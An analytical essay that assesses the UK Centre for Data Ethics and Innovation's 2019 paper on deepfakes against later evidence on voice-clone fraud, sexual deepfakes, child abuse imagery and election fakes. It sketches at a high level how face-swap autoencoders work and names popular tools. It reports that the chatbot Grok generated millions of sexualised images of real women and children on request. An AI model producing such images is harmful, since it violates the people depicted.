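# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2019 paper on deepfakes

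## What the 2019 paper was and how it defined deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has created or altered with artificial intelligence or other advanced software so that it misrepresents a person, object or event. The word became prominent in 2017, when a Reddit user of that name began posting pornographic videos that put other people's faces, typically those of celebrities, on adult performers' bodies. Within two years, newspapers and law professors were warning that deepfakes could swing elections. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, or "the Centre"), an advisory body that the UK government created in 2018, published an early official British response on 12 September 2019. Its *Snapshot Paper* was a short and fairly calm briefing on "Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation".

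### The Centre and its Snapshots

The Centre had an independent board of experts and a mandate to advise the government on AI and data-driven technology. The government had to consider the Centre's formal recommendations and respond to them publicly. The deepfakes paper did not trigger this duty because it offered informal advice instead. The Centre wrote that making formal recommendations was not the purpose of a briefing paper.

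When CDEI (2019) launched the series, it described a Snapshot as a 15 to 20 minute read for anyone interested in the ethics of new AI technology, on a topic that the board chose because the public was worried about it. The other two in the first batch covered smart speakers and AI in personal insurance. CDEI kept formal recommendations for its longer projects on online micro-targeting and algorithmic bias. A few months later, CDEI (2020) said more bluntly that the series existed because too much reporting on AI was prone to hype and non-experts needed help to separate fact from fiction. That purpose probably shaped the paper's tone, since writers who set out to correct hype tend to dwell on what has already happened.

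For the deepfakes paper, staff reviewed academic and "grey" literature (reports that appear outside journals) and spoke with seven people. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College and Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany worked on detecting fakes. Alan Zucconi, a developer at the London College of Communication, had written about how face swapping works. Tim Hwang directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Hwang had earlier been Google's global policy lead on AI, according to the author's note in Hwang's *Deepfakes* (2020). The other three, Alissa Davies, Lynette Webb and Clement Wolf, worked at Google, so four of the seven were current or former employees of the company, which owns YouTube. None of the seven came from a bank, a police force or an organisation for victims of abuse.

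A method like this can give a decent picture of what practitioners could make and detect in mid-2019, and of where they disagreed. It can't show how common deepfakes were or how fast that was changing, and it gives no basis for estimating probabilities. The Centre collected no data of its own, and took its count of pornographic deepfakes from Deeptrace, a Dutch start-up whose business was detecting deepfakes. The paper credited some opinions only to "a number of our interviewees", so readers can't tell whether a forensic scientist or a platform employee held them.

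### Four types of deepfake

The Centre defined deepfakes as visual and audio content that someone has "manipulated using advanced software" to change how a person, object or environment is presented. This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive or the use of AI specifically. It therefore includes a film studio's recreation of a dead actor for a sequel, which the Centre gave as a benign example. But the paper's introduction described deepfakes as "visual and audio disinformation", which is inconsistent with this definition because the government definition of disinformation in the first footnote requires an aim to deceive. Most of the paper follows the broader definition.

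The Centre then listed four types:

- Face replacement, or face swapping, puts one person's face onto another person's body in a video. The viewer sees the person whose face it is, and the identity of the body's owner disappears.
- Face re-enactment, or puppetry, leaves the face in place and changes its movements (mouth, eyebrows, eyes, tilt of the head) so that the person seems to say something they never said.
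- Face generation produces a picture of somebody who does not exist. The method in 2019 was the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one makes images and the other judges whether they look real.
- Speech synthesis builds a model of a person's voice, which can then read out text with that person's intonation and cadence. Voice cloning is the more common name for this now. Some products of the time offered invented voices of any age or gender instead.

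The list partly corrected the belief that deepfakes are mostly face swaps, which is the first of six "common myths" at the end of the paper. The Centre added that software could in theory also manipulate landscapes and whole moving bodies, but the paper covers only faces and voices.

The paper distinguished deepfakes from "shallowfakes", which need only basic editing, such as a false caption or a change of speed. Its main example was footage of Nancy Pelosi at a panel event, which someone had slowed down so that she seemed to be drunk and slurring her words. (The Centre called her a US Senator, but she was Speaker of the House of Representatives, as Hwang says.) Another clip, sped up, made the CNN reporter Jim Acosta look aggressive towards a White House staffer. Neither edit took any special skill, and both clips got wide coverage.

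The Centre did not say what separates "advanced software" from "basic techniques". Six days later, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019) drew a sharper distinction based on machine learning. It defined a deepfake as a video altered with machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces", and a cheap fake as anything made with simpler tools or none, including by hiring a lookalike. This test is easier to apply, but as worded it excludes a cloned voice on its own, which the Centre's list includes.

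### A video with no original

The Centre's definition does not easily cover videos that a model generates entirely from a typed description, which became easy to make only later. If the description asks for a well-known minister taking an envelope of cash, nobody has manipulated any existing footage, but one can still stretch the wording to fit because the video shows a real person in a false light. Even that reading does not cover a video of a burning hospital in a war zone where no such hospital ever stood, because there is no earlier object whose presentation has changed.

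The paper's own list of deepfake types already raised the same problem. The Centre counted face generation as one of its four types, although an invented face is not an edited recording and doesn't change how any real person is presented. The Centre most likely meant to include wholly synthetic content, but worded the definition around editing because that was what people mostly did with the tools of 2019. If so, text-to-video falls within the paper's subject, though it doesn't quite fit the wording of the definition.

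Later British definitions covered created content as well as manipulated content. For *Behind the Deepfake*, Tvesha Sippy and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 1,403 adults in 2024. They cited the Centre's definition but widened "manipulated" to "manipulated or created" and narrowed "advanced software" to machine learning methods. The same summer, *Deepfake Defences*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defined deepfakes as content that someone has "generated or manipulated using AI" and that misrepresents someone or something. Ofcom explained that newer generative tools, which make wholly new content, had overtaken the methods behind the first deepfakes. A government market study, *Deepfake detection technology*, uses nearly the same definition as Ofcom.

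These versions also add misrepresentation. A film's recreation of an actor whom everyone in the cinema knows to be dead is a deepfake by the 2019 definition, but arguably not by Ofcom's.

### The judgement and the watch list

The Centre judged that high-quality deepfakes were still hard to make without specialist skill and software, and that no deepfake of a politician had yet been convincing enough to distort public debate. But crude deepfakes were doing harm, especially in pornography, and shallowfakes were a growing concern. The Centre said that legislation would not be enough and that Britain also needed screening technology and public education. It also said the government should take care not to suppress harmless uses in film and marketing.

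All of this concerned "near term" risks, a phrase the Centre never defined. For anything beyond, it asked researchers, journalists and policymakers to keep watching for developments that might change the level of threat, and named five:

1. new ways of making deepfakes that need less training data or less powerful hardware;
2. cheap software for ordinary consumers, with which individuals could produce sophisticated content;
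3. breakthroughs in speech synthesis, which people could combine with face replacement or re-enactment to make highly convincing videos;
4. the volume and quality of academic work on detection, and how much money research councils, foundations and other donors put into it;
5. the resources that social media platforms commit to better detection.

Items 1 to 3 are about attack and the last two are about defence. None has a date, a probability or a threshold, so it is unclear how much platform spending would lower the threat or how little would raise it.

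Other forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes a Wired article about one such bet. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet a cocktail that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year, and that it would pass two million views before anyone debunked it. Nine months before the Centre's paper, Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, noted that deepfakes had played no part in that year's US midterms and bet that they would make no "significant appearance" in the 2020 elections either. That forecast has a firm date, although "significant" is vague. Dated forecasts in this field could also fail quickly. The Outline reported that an expert had expected easy face-swapping software within a year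 or two, but a coder on Reddit built an app in two months.

The Centre came closest to a forecast when it said that if the technology went on developing, "as many expect it will", the barriers to making deepfakes would fall and their quality would rise. Nobody can score that for accuracy, but one can check the present-tense claims against the facts of September 2019. One can also check whether each development on the watch list happened, and whether the threat changed when it did. The Centre said "for now" when it called deepfakes "hard to make", and it named the developments that could change this, so it would be unfair to mark the claim as an error because it stopped being true some years later.

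The body of the paper doesn't discuss fraud, which is a large omission. The closest it comes is the phrase "financial gain" in a footnote quoting the government's definition of disinformation. Even the watch list's item on speech treats a synthetic voice as a soundtrack for a fake video, and doesn't mention how a voice alone could be used to deceive someone over the telephone.

### Other forecasts of the time

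The paper quotes the alarm the Centre was answering. *The Guardian* had called deepfakes the place "where truth goes to die", and *The Times* had run a headline saying they threatened the world order. Behind the headlines were two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose long article *Deep Fakes* first appeared online in July 2018. In *Disinformation on Steroids*, a shorter version of their case written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, they imagined a video of a candidate "uttering despicable things" a day before the vote, a fake recording of Donald Trump promising Vladimir Putin not to defend certain NATO allies, and an Israeli soldier falsely shown committing an atrocity.

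Most of these scenarios describe what could happen, so they are no easier to check than the watch list. But Chesney and Citron also predicted outright that robust tools and services for hire would be cheaply available to anyone "not long from now". The Centre only told people to look out for such software. The two sides were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. Chesney and Citron also expected the law to have limited reach, since the maker of a fake is often impossible to identify or lives abroad.

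Hwang, whom the Centre had interviewed, concluded in May 2020, writing for NATO's centre on strategic communications, that the threat was "somewhat narrower than is frequently portrayed" and that making and detecting fakes were heading for a long stalemate. Hwang gave a reason that the Centre's paper lacks, which is that detection systems learn from examples. A face-swapping app with a million users puts many examples of its output online, and detectors trained on them will catch its fakes. A model that a well-funded team builds for one operation provides no examples until the fake is released. In a separate assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang again argued that detection could keep crude fakes "largely at bay" and that tailored ones from sophisticated actors were the greater threat over time.

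If that is right, cheap consumer software, the second item on the Centre's list, should matter less than it seems to. But the argument depends on someone running a detector on the fake before its audience sees it. Chesney and Citron had already pointed out that some of the most damaging fakes might never pass through social media and might go straight to the few people they were meant to fool. Hwang was writing about propaganda, which needs a large public, unlike a fake nude that circulates in one school.

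### What became of the Centre

When the government founded the Centre, there was talk of making it independent by statute. That never happened, and in 2023 ministers moved it wholly inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That September the department closed the Centre's advisory board, which then had eight experts, without a public announcement. The Record broke the news in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, told The Record that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. The department replied that the appointments had been for a fixed term and that it now drew on a wider pool of expertise. On 6 February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which said the new name better matched its mission of helping organisations adopt AI responsibly (Responsible Technology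 Adoption Unit, 2024).

The closest thing to a successor to the deepfakes paper is *The Future of Synthetic Media*, which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published in November 2024. The DRCF brings together the UK regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Like the Centre, its staff read the literature and talked to experts, though they consulted more widely. They also set a horizon of three to five years and wrote five scenarios, neither of which the Centre had done. The scenarios include reliable labelling of synthetic content across all platforms, stalled technology and a collapse of trust in media. Fraud is prominent among the risks. The scenarios carry no probabilities, but the people the DRCF consulted agreed that synthetic media would become harder to tell from other content within the period, a prediction that can be checked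 by the end of 2029. They could not agree on what a deepfake is. Some said it must deceive, so a "good" deepfake would be a contradiction in terms, and others said it must show a real person.

Two months later the Centre's old team stopped operating as a unit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that the unit's public-sector work would go to the Government Digital Service, its AI assurance work to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its public attitudes researchers to a digital inclusion team.

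## How hard deepfakes are to make, and their use in fraud

CDEI was right in 2019 that good deepfakes took specialist skill. Its claim that they also needed "professional software that is not yet widely available" is harder to defend, because anyone with a suitable computer could already use FakeApp, a face-swapping program that CDEI itself named. FakeApp's results were usually poor because good ones took a lot of manual work.

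### Face replacement step by step

The Centre took its account of the method from Alan Zucconi's tutorials, which divide the work into extraction, training and creation. Here, A is the person whose face the viewer will see, and B is the person whose body is in the video.

Extraction means collecting pictures of both faces. Zucconi, in *A Practical Tutorial for FakeApp*, asks for hundreds, which in practice means cutting a video of each person into frames. The program then finds the face in every frame, crops it and turns it upright. This goes wrong "fairly often", so the user has to check the results and fix them by hand.

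Training uses an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder E compresses a picture of a face into a much smaller set of numbers, and a decoder D tries to rebuild the picture from them. If you train one autoencoder on A and another on B, you can't combine them, because each invents its own way of describing a face. Zucconi (2018), in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes*, explains the trick that solved this: both people share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder. D_A only ever practises on A, and D_B only on B. Training continues until, for any picture a of A and any picture b of B,

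D_A(E(a)) ≈ a and D_B(E(b)) ≈ b.

Since E has to serve both decoders, it learns to record what the two faces have in common, mainly expression and angle. Each decoder supplies the rest from what it has learned about its own person. To make the swap, one gives A's decoder a description of B:

D_A(E(b)) = A's face with B's expression.

The Centre's paper reverses this step. It calls A the "source" and B the "target", and says to encode the source image and rebuild it with the target's decoder. That is D_B(E(a)), which produces B's face with A's expression. Zucconi's tutorial confirms the error, as does a developer's note on the code-sharing site GitHub that relays an explanation from the original program's makers. The paper's next sentence correctly describes the result as the source's features following the target's expressions, so the error was probably a drafting slip, and it doesn't affect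 the paper's conclusions.

The Centre called creation the most technically challenging stage of making a deepfake. It involves repeating the face swap for every frame and pasting each new face back into the picture. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, and a viewer may notice even a handful of bad ones.

Zucconi, in *How To Create The Perfect DeepFakes*, lists what usually spoiled a deepfake. FakeApp worked on faces of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the new face looked blurred in a high-definition video. Shadows were difficult because the network had to work out the shape of a head from flat pictures. The program blended the edges of the face crudely, which showed if the two people had different skin tones. Zucconi advised picking two people who looked alike, filming them in similar light, and perhaps training three separate models for front, three-quarter and side views. The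 process needed an NVIDIA graphics card and hours of computing. Many of the comments under the tutorials are error messages from people who never got the program to run, and one reader gave up on a one-minute clip after 24 hours of training.

The other main video method, face re-enactment, needed just one video of the victim, but the victim had to face the camera and keep fairly still. Neither method produced sound. According to the Centre, the maker also needed a voice impersonator and had to match the voice to the lips.

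### Less data, simpler software and better voices

All three technical developments on the Centre's watch list have since happened.

Roop, a free program from 2023, is the clearest example of a face replacement technique that needs less training data or less powerful hardware. It needs one photograph of the person whose face will be added, and the user does no training because roop uses a general model already trained on a large collection of faces. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists the top deepfake programs on GitHub as of December 2025 and credits roop with a "viral explosion" of face swapping. Deep-Live-Cam, also on the list, swaps faces live on a webcam, also from one photograph. According to the list, it was popular in fraud in 2024 and 2025.

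Diffusion models made even B's footage unnecessary. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time, and can then gradually turn pure noise into a picture that fits a written description. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, was free and ran on a home graphics card. Users could also teach it a particular person's face with a few photographs.

The watch list's next item was cheap consumer software. The Centre had looked at an early example, the Chinese app Zao, and found it crude because it could only put the user's face into film scenes that its makers had prepared. By 2024, 8% of the British adults surveyed by Sippy and colleagues had made a deepfake. In 2025 the European Parliament's *Children and deepfakes* noted that making one used to take powerful tools but now took only free mobile apps and limited digital skills. Google's Veo 3, released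 in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2, released that September, generate video with synchronised speech and sound from a typed description. In *Deepfakes Year in Review*, on the blog of the detection company BitMind, Miyachi (2026) wrote that anyone could now produce a polished video with a storyline in minutes. BitMind has a commercial motive to say so, but this is a fair description of what these products do.

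Speech synthesis, the third item, had moved further by September 2019 than the paper suggests. Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, also on the GitHub list, came out that summer and could imitate a voice from about five seconds of audio, though the result sounded rough. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which needs a three-second recording and sounds much more natural. Cloning a voice cost $10,000 in computing until late 2022, after which start-ups offered it for a few dollars, according to the detection company DeepMedia, which Reuters quoted in a story republished by The African Mirror. The consumer site Security.org, in *2026 Deepfakes Guide and Statistics*, says that three seconds of audio can be enough for an "85 percent voice match". The percentage means little without an explanation of how the match was measured, but the three-second figure agrees with Microsoft's work.

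Siwei Lyu, another of the Centre's interviewees, reviewed the technology at the end of 2025. Lyu (2026) wrote that deepfaked faces, voices and whole-body performances had improved far more than many experts had expected a few years earlier, and could now reliably fool non-experts in many everyday situations. Fortune (2025) ran the article under a headline saying that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Lyu was more careful about video, and singled out low-resolution calls and social media clips. A long, sharp video that can pass a forensic examination is harder to make, but most deceptions don't need one.

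By November 2026, live generation was an ordinary part of the problem. *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), a page that the security company DeepStrike updated that month, lists it with video compression and unfamiliar speakers among the reasons people miss fakes. It also describes attackers who bypass the camera in online identity checks by feeding generated video directly into the software. The Centre's judgement that convincing deepfakes were hard to make was sound in 2019, but it stopped being true for voices around 2023 and for most purposes by 2025 at the latest.

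### The figure of eight million

If deepfakes are easy to make, their number should have grown sharply. The UK government's press release *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (5 February 2026) says that people shared an estimated eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, but it gives no source.

The same number had appeared a year earlier as a forecast. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, an undated case study that Biometric Update covered in February 2025, gives "a projected eight million" for 2025, also without a source. The European Parliament's briefing repeated the projection. After the year ended, the press release presented the number as an estimate of how many deepfakes people had shared. Two weeks later, the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated as fact that "around eight million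 deepfakes were shared". None of these pages mentions a count made after the forecast.

Other writers, including Lyu and Miyachi, credit the number to DeepStrike. Khalil, who works there, says this is a mistake that arose because earlier versions of the DeepStrike page repeated the UK government's estimate and people then cited the page as the source.

The 2023 figure is easier to trace. On 30 May 2023 Reuters published *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), a story about the coming US election. In the version that appeared in The Star as *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023), DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, estimates that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media worldwide that year. The baseline was therefore also a forecast, made with seven months of the year left, and it didn't include still images. Eight million is exactly sixteen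 times 500,000, which is what you get if the number doubles every six months for two years. Somebody probably applied a doubling time to DeepMedia's forecast, though no document confirms this.

The annual growth rates quoted with the figure don't match it either. Lyu's article gives nearly 900%, and Miyachi gives nearly 1,500%. As Khalil points out, a sixteenfold rise over two years is fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth. Miyachi's 1,500% is the increase over the whole two years.

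Other counts differ widely because they cover different things. Sippy and colleagues cite a company called Home Security Heroes, which counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, less than a fifth of DeepMedia's forecast for that year. Khalil reports that Resemble AI, a voice-technology company, linked 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks in news reports from the first half of 2026, and that one high-volume tool made a large share of them. If a few publicised cases can involve millions of files in six months, eight million for a whole year may be far too low when images are included.

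The figure is compatible with a large increase in deepfakes, which the spread of free tools makes very likely anyway, but it doesn't measure how fast their number is growing or what share of them does harm. A survey at least has a known number of respondents. In Ofcom's 2024 poll, 43% of respondents aged 16 and over believed they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months. Some of them were surely wrong, and other respondents will have seen one without noticing.

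### Fraud by voice and video

In March 2019, six months before the Centre published its paper, a fraudster who sounded like the head of a UK energy firm's German parent company phoned the firm's chief executive. The caller asked for €220,000 (about $243,000) to be sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive paid. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) relied on the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, for this account, including the claim that AI produced the voice.

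The story was in the press before the Centre published its paper. Sjouwerman (2019), in *AI Used For Social Engineering*, quoted it on 30 August, 13 days before the paper came out, and The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) followed on 2 September. The paper also discusses Zao, which was released at the end of August, so the Centre was still adding news at that point.

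A cloned voice on the telephone doesn't have to match any video. The line carries a narrow band of sound and loses parts of it, which hides flaws, and the victim expects a boss or grandchild to sound a bit odd on a bad connection. The caller only has to convince one hurried person for a few minutes. The Centre had a far higher standard in mind when it looked for a deepfake of a politician good enough to distort public debate.

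In May 2023 a fraudster in China used face swapping on a WeChat video call to pose as the victim's friend and obtained about $620,000, according to the security company ZeroFox, which still described successful scams of this kind as rare. In the best-known case, in 2024, a finance employee at the British engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic (Raza, 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed*). Raza adds that scam calls to families, such as those about fake kidnappings or grandchildren supposedly in trouble, make up a larger share of reported incidents than corporate cases.

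For money lost, the best official figures come from the FBI, whose Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land gives the main numbers:

| Complaints to the FBI centre in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |

Complaints that mention AI accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was around $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and that losses to all investment scams were $8.6 billion. AARP, the American organisation for older people, puts the losses of older adults at $352 million.

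HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* explains that the FBI's category covers fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as voice clones and videos. It isn't clear how much of the $893 million involved a fake face or voice, so the whole sum shouldn't be called deepfake fraud. The FBI also accepts that its count may be too low, and a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic won't have mentioned AI. Raza cites the same centre for losses "in the billions" from fraud with synthetic media, which is hard to reconcile with a total of under one billion for AI of every kind.

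Private counts are no more reliable. Resemble AI found 1,567 incidents worldwide in 2025, with more than $1.28 billion in documented fraud losses, but over 80% of the incidents had no disclosed financial damage, so a few very large cases can make up most of the total. It found much lower losses for the first half of 2026, but Khalil, who reports both results, warns that late reporting and a different mix of cases could explain the drop. Entrust, which checks identities online, found deepfakes in one in five biometric fraud attempts on its network, a share of fraud attempts rather than of customers.

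The British evidence is more limited. In the government's February 2026 press release, Nik Adams of the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, said that criminals were increasingly using AI to impersonate trusted people, but he gave no figures.

Much everyday deception will never be counted in any of these totals, because a buyer who loses only the price of a bottle of pills is unlikely to call the police. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found TikTok and Instagram videos in which deepfaked academics and public health leaders promoted supplements. Eight videos from one account used deepfakes of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England. One of the people impersonated told Full Fact that a friend's wife was almost taken in, until her daughter said that the video was obviously fake.

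### Whether fraud belonged in the paper

The Centre could reply that its subject was disinformation, which most people understand as lies told to the public, and that a fraudulent phone call to one executive is a matter for the police. Also, only one case had been well publicised, and a short briefing has to leave things out.

But the paper was not limited to deception of the public. It gave a good deal of space to pornographic deepfakes, while noting that most of their viewers know the footage is doctored. Its footnote on disinformation mentions "financial gain", and its list of deepfake types includes speech synthesis, so cloned voices were already within its scope. The defence explains why there was no section on fraud, but not why a paper with a list of developments to watch never suggested that a cloned voice alone might do harm.

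The omission also affected the Centre's advice, which was to assess a suspicious video by considering how reliable its source is and searching for other versions online. Neither step helps much during a phone call. The FBI's later guidance, which Khalil summarises, is to agree a secret word with trusted contacts and to verify requests independently, using contact details from a known source. These precautions need no new technology, so in March 2019 the energy firm's executive could have verified the request by ringing Germany back.

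## Sexual images, elections and trust in genuine recordings

The paper left out fraud, but it treated pornographic deepfakes as a harm that was already happening. It treated swung elections and false denials of genuine footage mostly as future risks. That ranking has held up well. Sexual deepfakes have since spread to schoolchildren, while there is still no good evidence that a deepfake has changed an election result.

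### Sexual images

The Centre's main evidence was Deeptrace's figure of 8,000 pornographic deepfakes on adult websites. The Centre thought many of them were crude and most viewers knew they were fake, but argued that this didn't lessen the distress of the people shown. One of its examples was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose face someone had put into a pornographic video that people shared more than 40,000 times. If the Centre was right, these videos can cause harm without fooling anyone, so existing software was already good enough to cause it.

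The figure was already out of date. It is almost certainly a rounding of the 7,964 videos that Deeptrace had found by December 2018, according to The Next Web (2019). Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), published a few weeks after the Centre's paper, put the total at 14,678. Press reports called this a doubling, though the rise is 84%. Pornography made up 96% of these videos, and the four largest sites devoted to deepfake pornography had about 134 million views in total. All the pornographic videos showed women, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

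The largest known burst of sexual fakes came at the start of 2026. In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated how many were sexual and cited a separate estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. AI Forensics published a third analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

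| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or just over 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | Anyone in "minimal attire" | 53% |

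None of these definitions requires the person to be real or unwilling, so the totals are not counts of victims. But if even a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman without her consent, that would be 180,000 in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material until it closed in 2025, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so its margin of error is about a fifth either way.

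The Grok episode also supports the Centre's argument that a fake can hurt people without deceiving anybody. The pictures came from a chatbot's own account, often in reply to a public request, so few viewers can have thought they were real. The women were still angry, and one told Grok, "I didn't give you my permission". X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. However, Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's app and website.

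### Children and other ordinary targets

The Centre partly foresaw that ordinary women would be targets. It wrote that celebrities appeared to be the primary victims but not the only ones, and mentioned the women targeted with DeepNude, an app that made crude pictures of what people might look like undressed. The app's makers had withdrawn it by September 2019. But the paper never mentions children as victims, and it discusses young people only as an audience for lessons on spotting fakes. This was a serious gap, because one pupil could use such an app on another.

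In a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol, an estimated 1.2 million children said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and the researchers scaled up the answers using population data. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so the total is a rough estimate. But the samples were nationally representative, which makes this much better evidence than a count of fakes found online. The estimate can also miss cases, since children can only report fakes they know about.

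British figures come mostly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down. IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. According to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026), the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, of which 268 met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. In the whole of 2025 it received 397, of which 221 met the definition. Children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025, so some of the rise could come from more of them using the option.

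The IWF's analysts also search for such material themselves. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that they found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and that girls appeared in 98% of those for which they had recorded age and sex. The number of videos rose faster. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 for 2025, often showing real and recognisable children, and gives the increase as 26,362%, which implies a starting point of 13 videos. AI material remains a small proportion of everything people report to the charity, according to IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026).

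### Political deepfakes

The Centre wrote that no convincing deepfake of a politician had yet distorted public debate. Its nearest example was a spoof video, released in May 2018 by a Belgian party, the Sp.a, in which Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The video upset enough viewers that the party had to explain it was fake. The Centre also repeated Chesney and Citron's fear that, just before polling day, someone might release a fake of a politician committing a crime.

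Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the vote was off and that she was withdrawing. It told her supporters not to vote. A year later Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, said that such a video in Britain "will move a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Connolly won, but that doesn't refute his claim, because a candidate with a big lead can lose some votes and still win. Rangarajan didn't estimate how many votes she lost because of the video.

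Also in October 2025, a fabricated video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. In The House's *As the first MP to be deepfaked*, Freeman claims to be the first MP to suffer a deepfake disinformation attack, which is doubtful because a fake recording of Keir Starmer swearing at staff circulated in 2023. No MPs were being elected that week, so the video harmed Freeman's reputation and constituents who wanted to know which party their MP belonged to.

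Studies of whole campaigns have mostly been reassuring. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes in the 2024 British general election and no evidence that they had affected the result. Full Fact told Parliament that "traditional political spin" and false stories on social media had defined the campaign, rather than sophisticated deepfakes. But experts and politicians interviewed for PoliticsHome's *MPs racing to tackle AI deepfakes ahead of next elections* said the threat had changed by 2026. They worried less about a single viral fake than about a flood of synthetic content.

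Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) reports that the pollster surveyed 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Cooke (2026) reported that 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a politician in the month before the vote, and that 56% of what they saw was negative. Demos called this a "democratic emergency", but the question was broad enough to cover an obvious joke about Donald Trump, who was one of the people shown. The Independent's *UK faces ‘democratic emergency’ as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026) adds that 43% of respondents were not confident that they could recognise a deepfake, so their reports of having seen one are not very reliable. The poll also did not measure whether people believed what they saw or voted differently because of it.

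Checks on actual content in the same elections found fewer serious cases. In a pilot, the Electoral Commission's software flagged 147 of about three million posts, and Commission staff judged ten of those to be "really quite misleading". Rangarajan said they hadn't had "a giant effect". Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes a fake picture of a Reform MP and a fake video of voters praising Reform and Restore, but the charity's biggest investigation of the campaign was about misleading bar charts in leaflets. Campaigns also still used ordinary editing. Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) reports that Reform spent an estimated £20,000 to £25,000 advertising a selectively edited video of the Scottish Labour leader, Anas Sarwar, in a Scottish by-election in 2025.

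Full Fact also looked at AI misinformation beyond elections, working with the University of Westminster to assess 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classes 94 of the items as substantively false or misleading. Of all 112, only 46 had the potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as a riot, a scam or damage to someone's health, and the other 66 had little or no such potential. The items were not a complete or random sample, so these proportions don't describe AI content in general, and the harm figures refer to potential rather than observed harm.

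### Whether a fake can change votes

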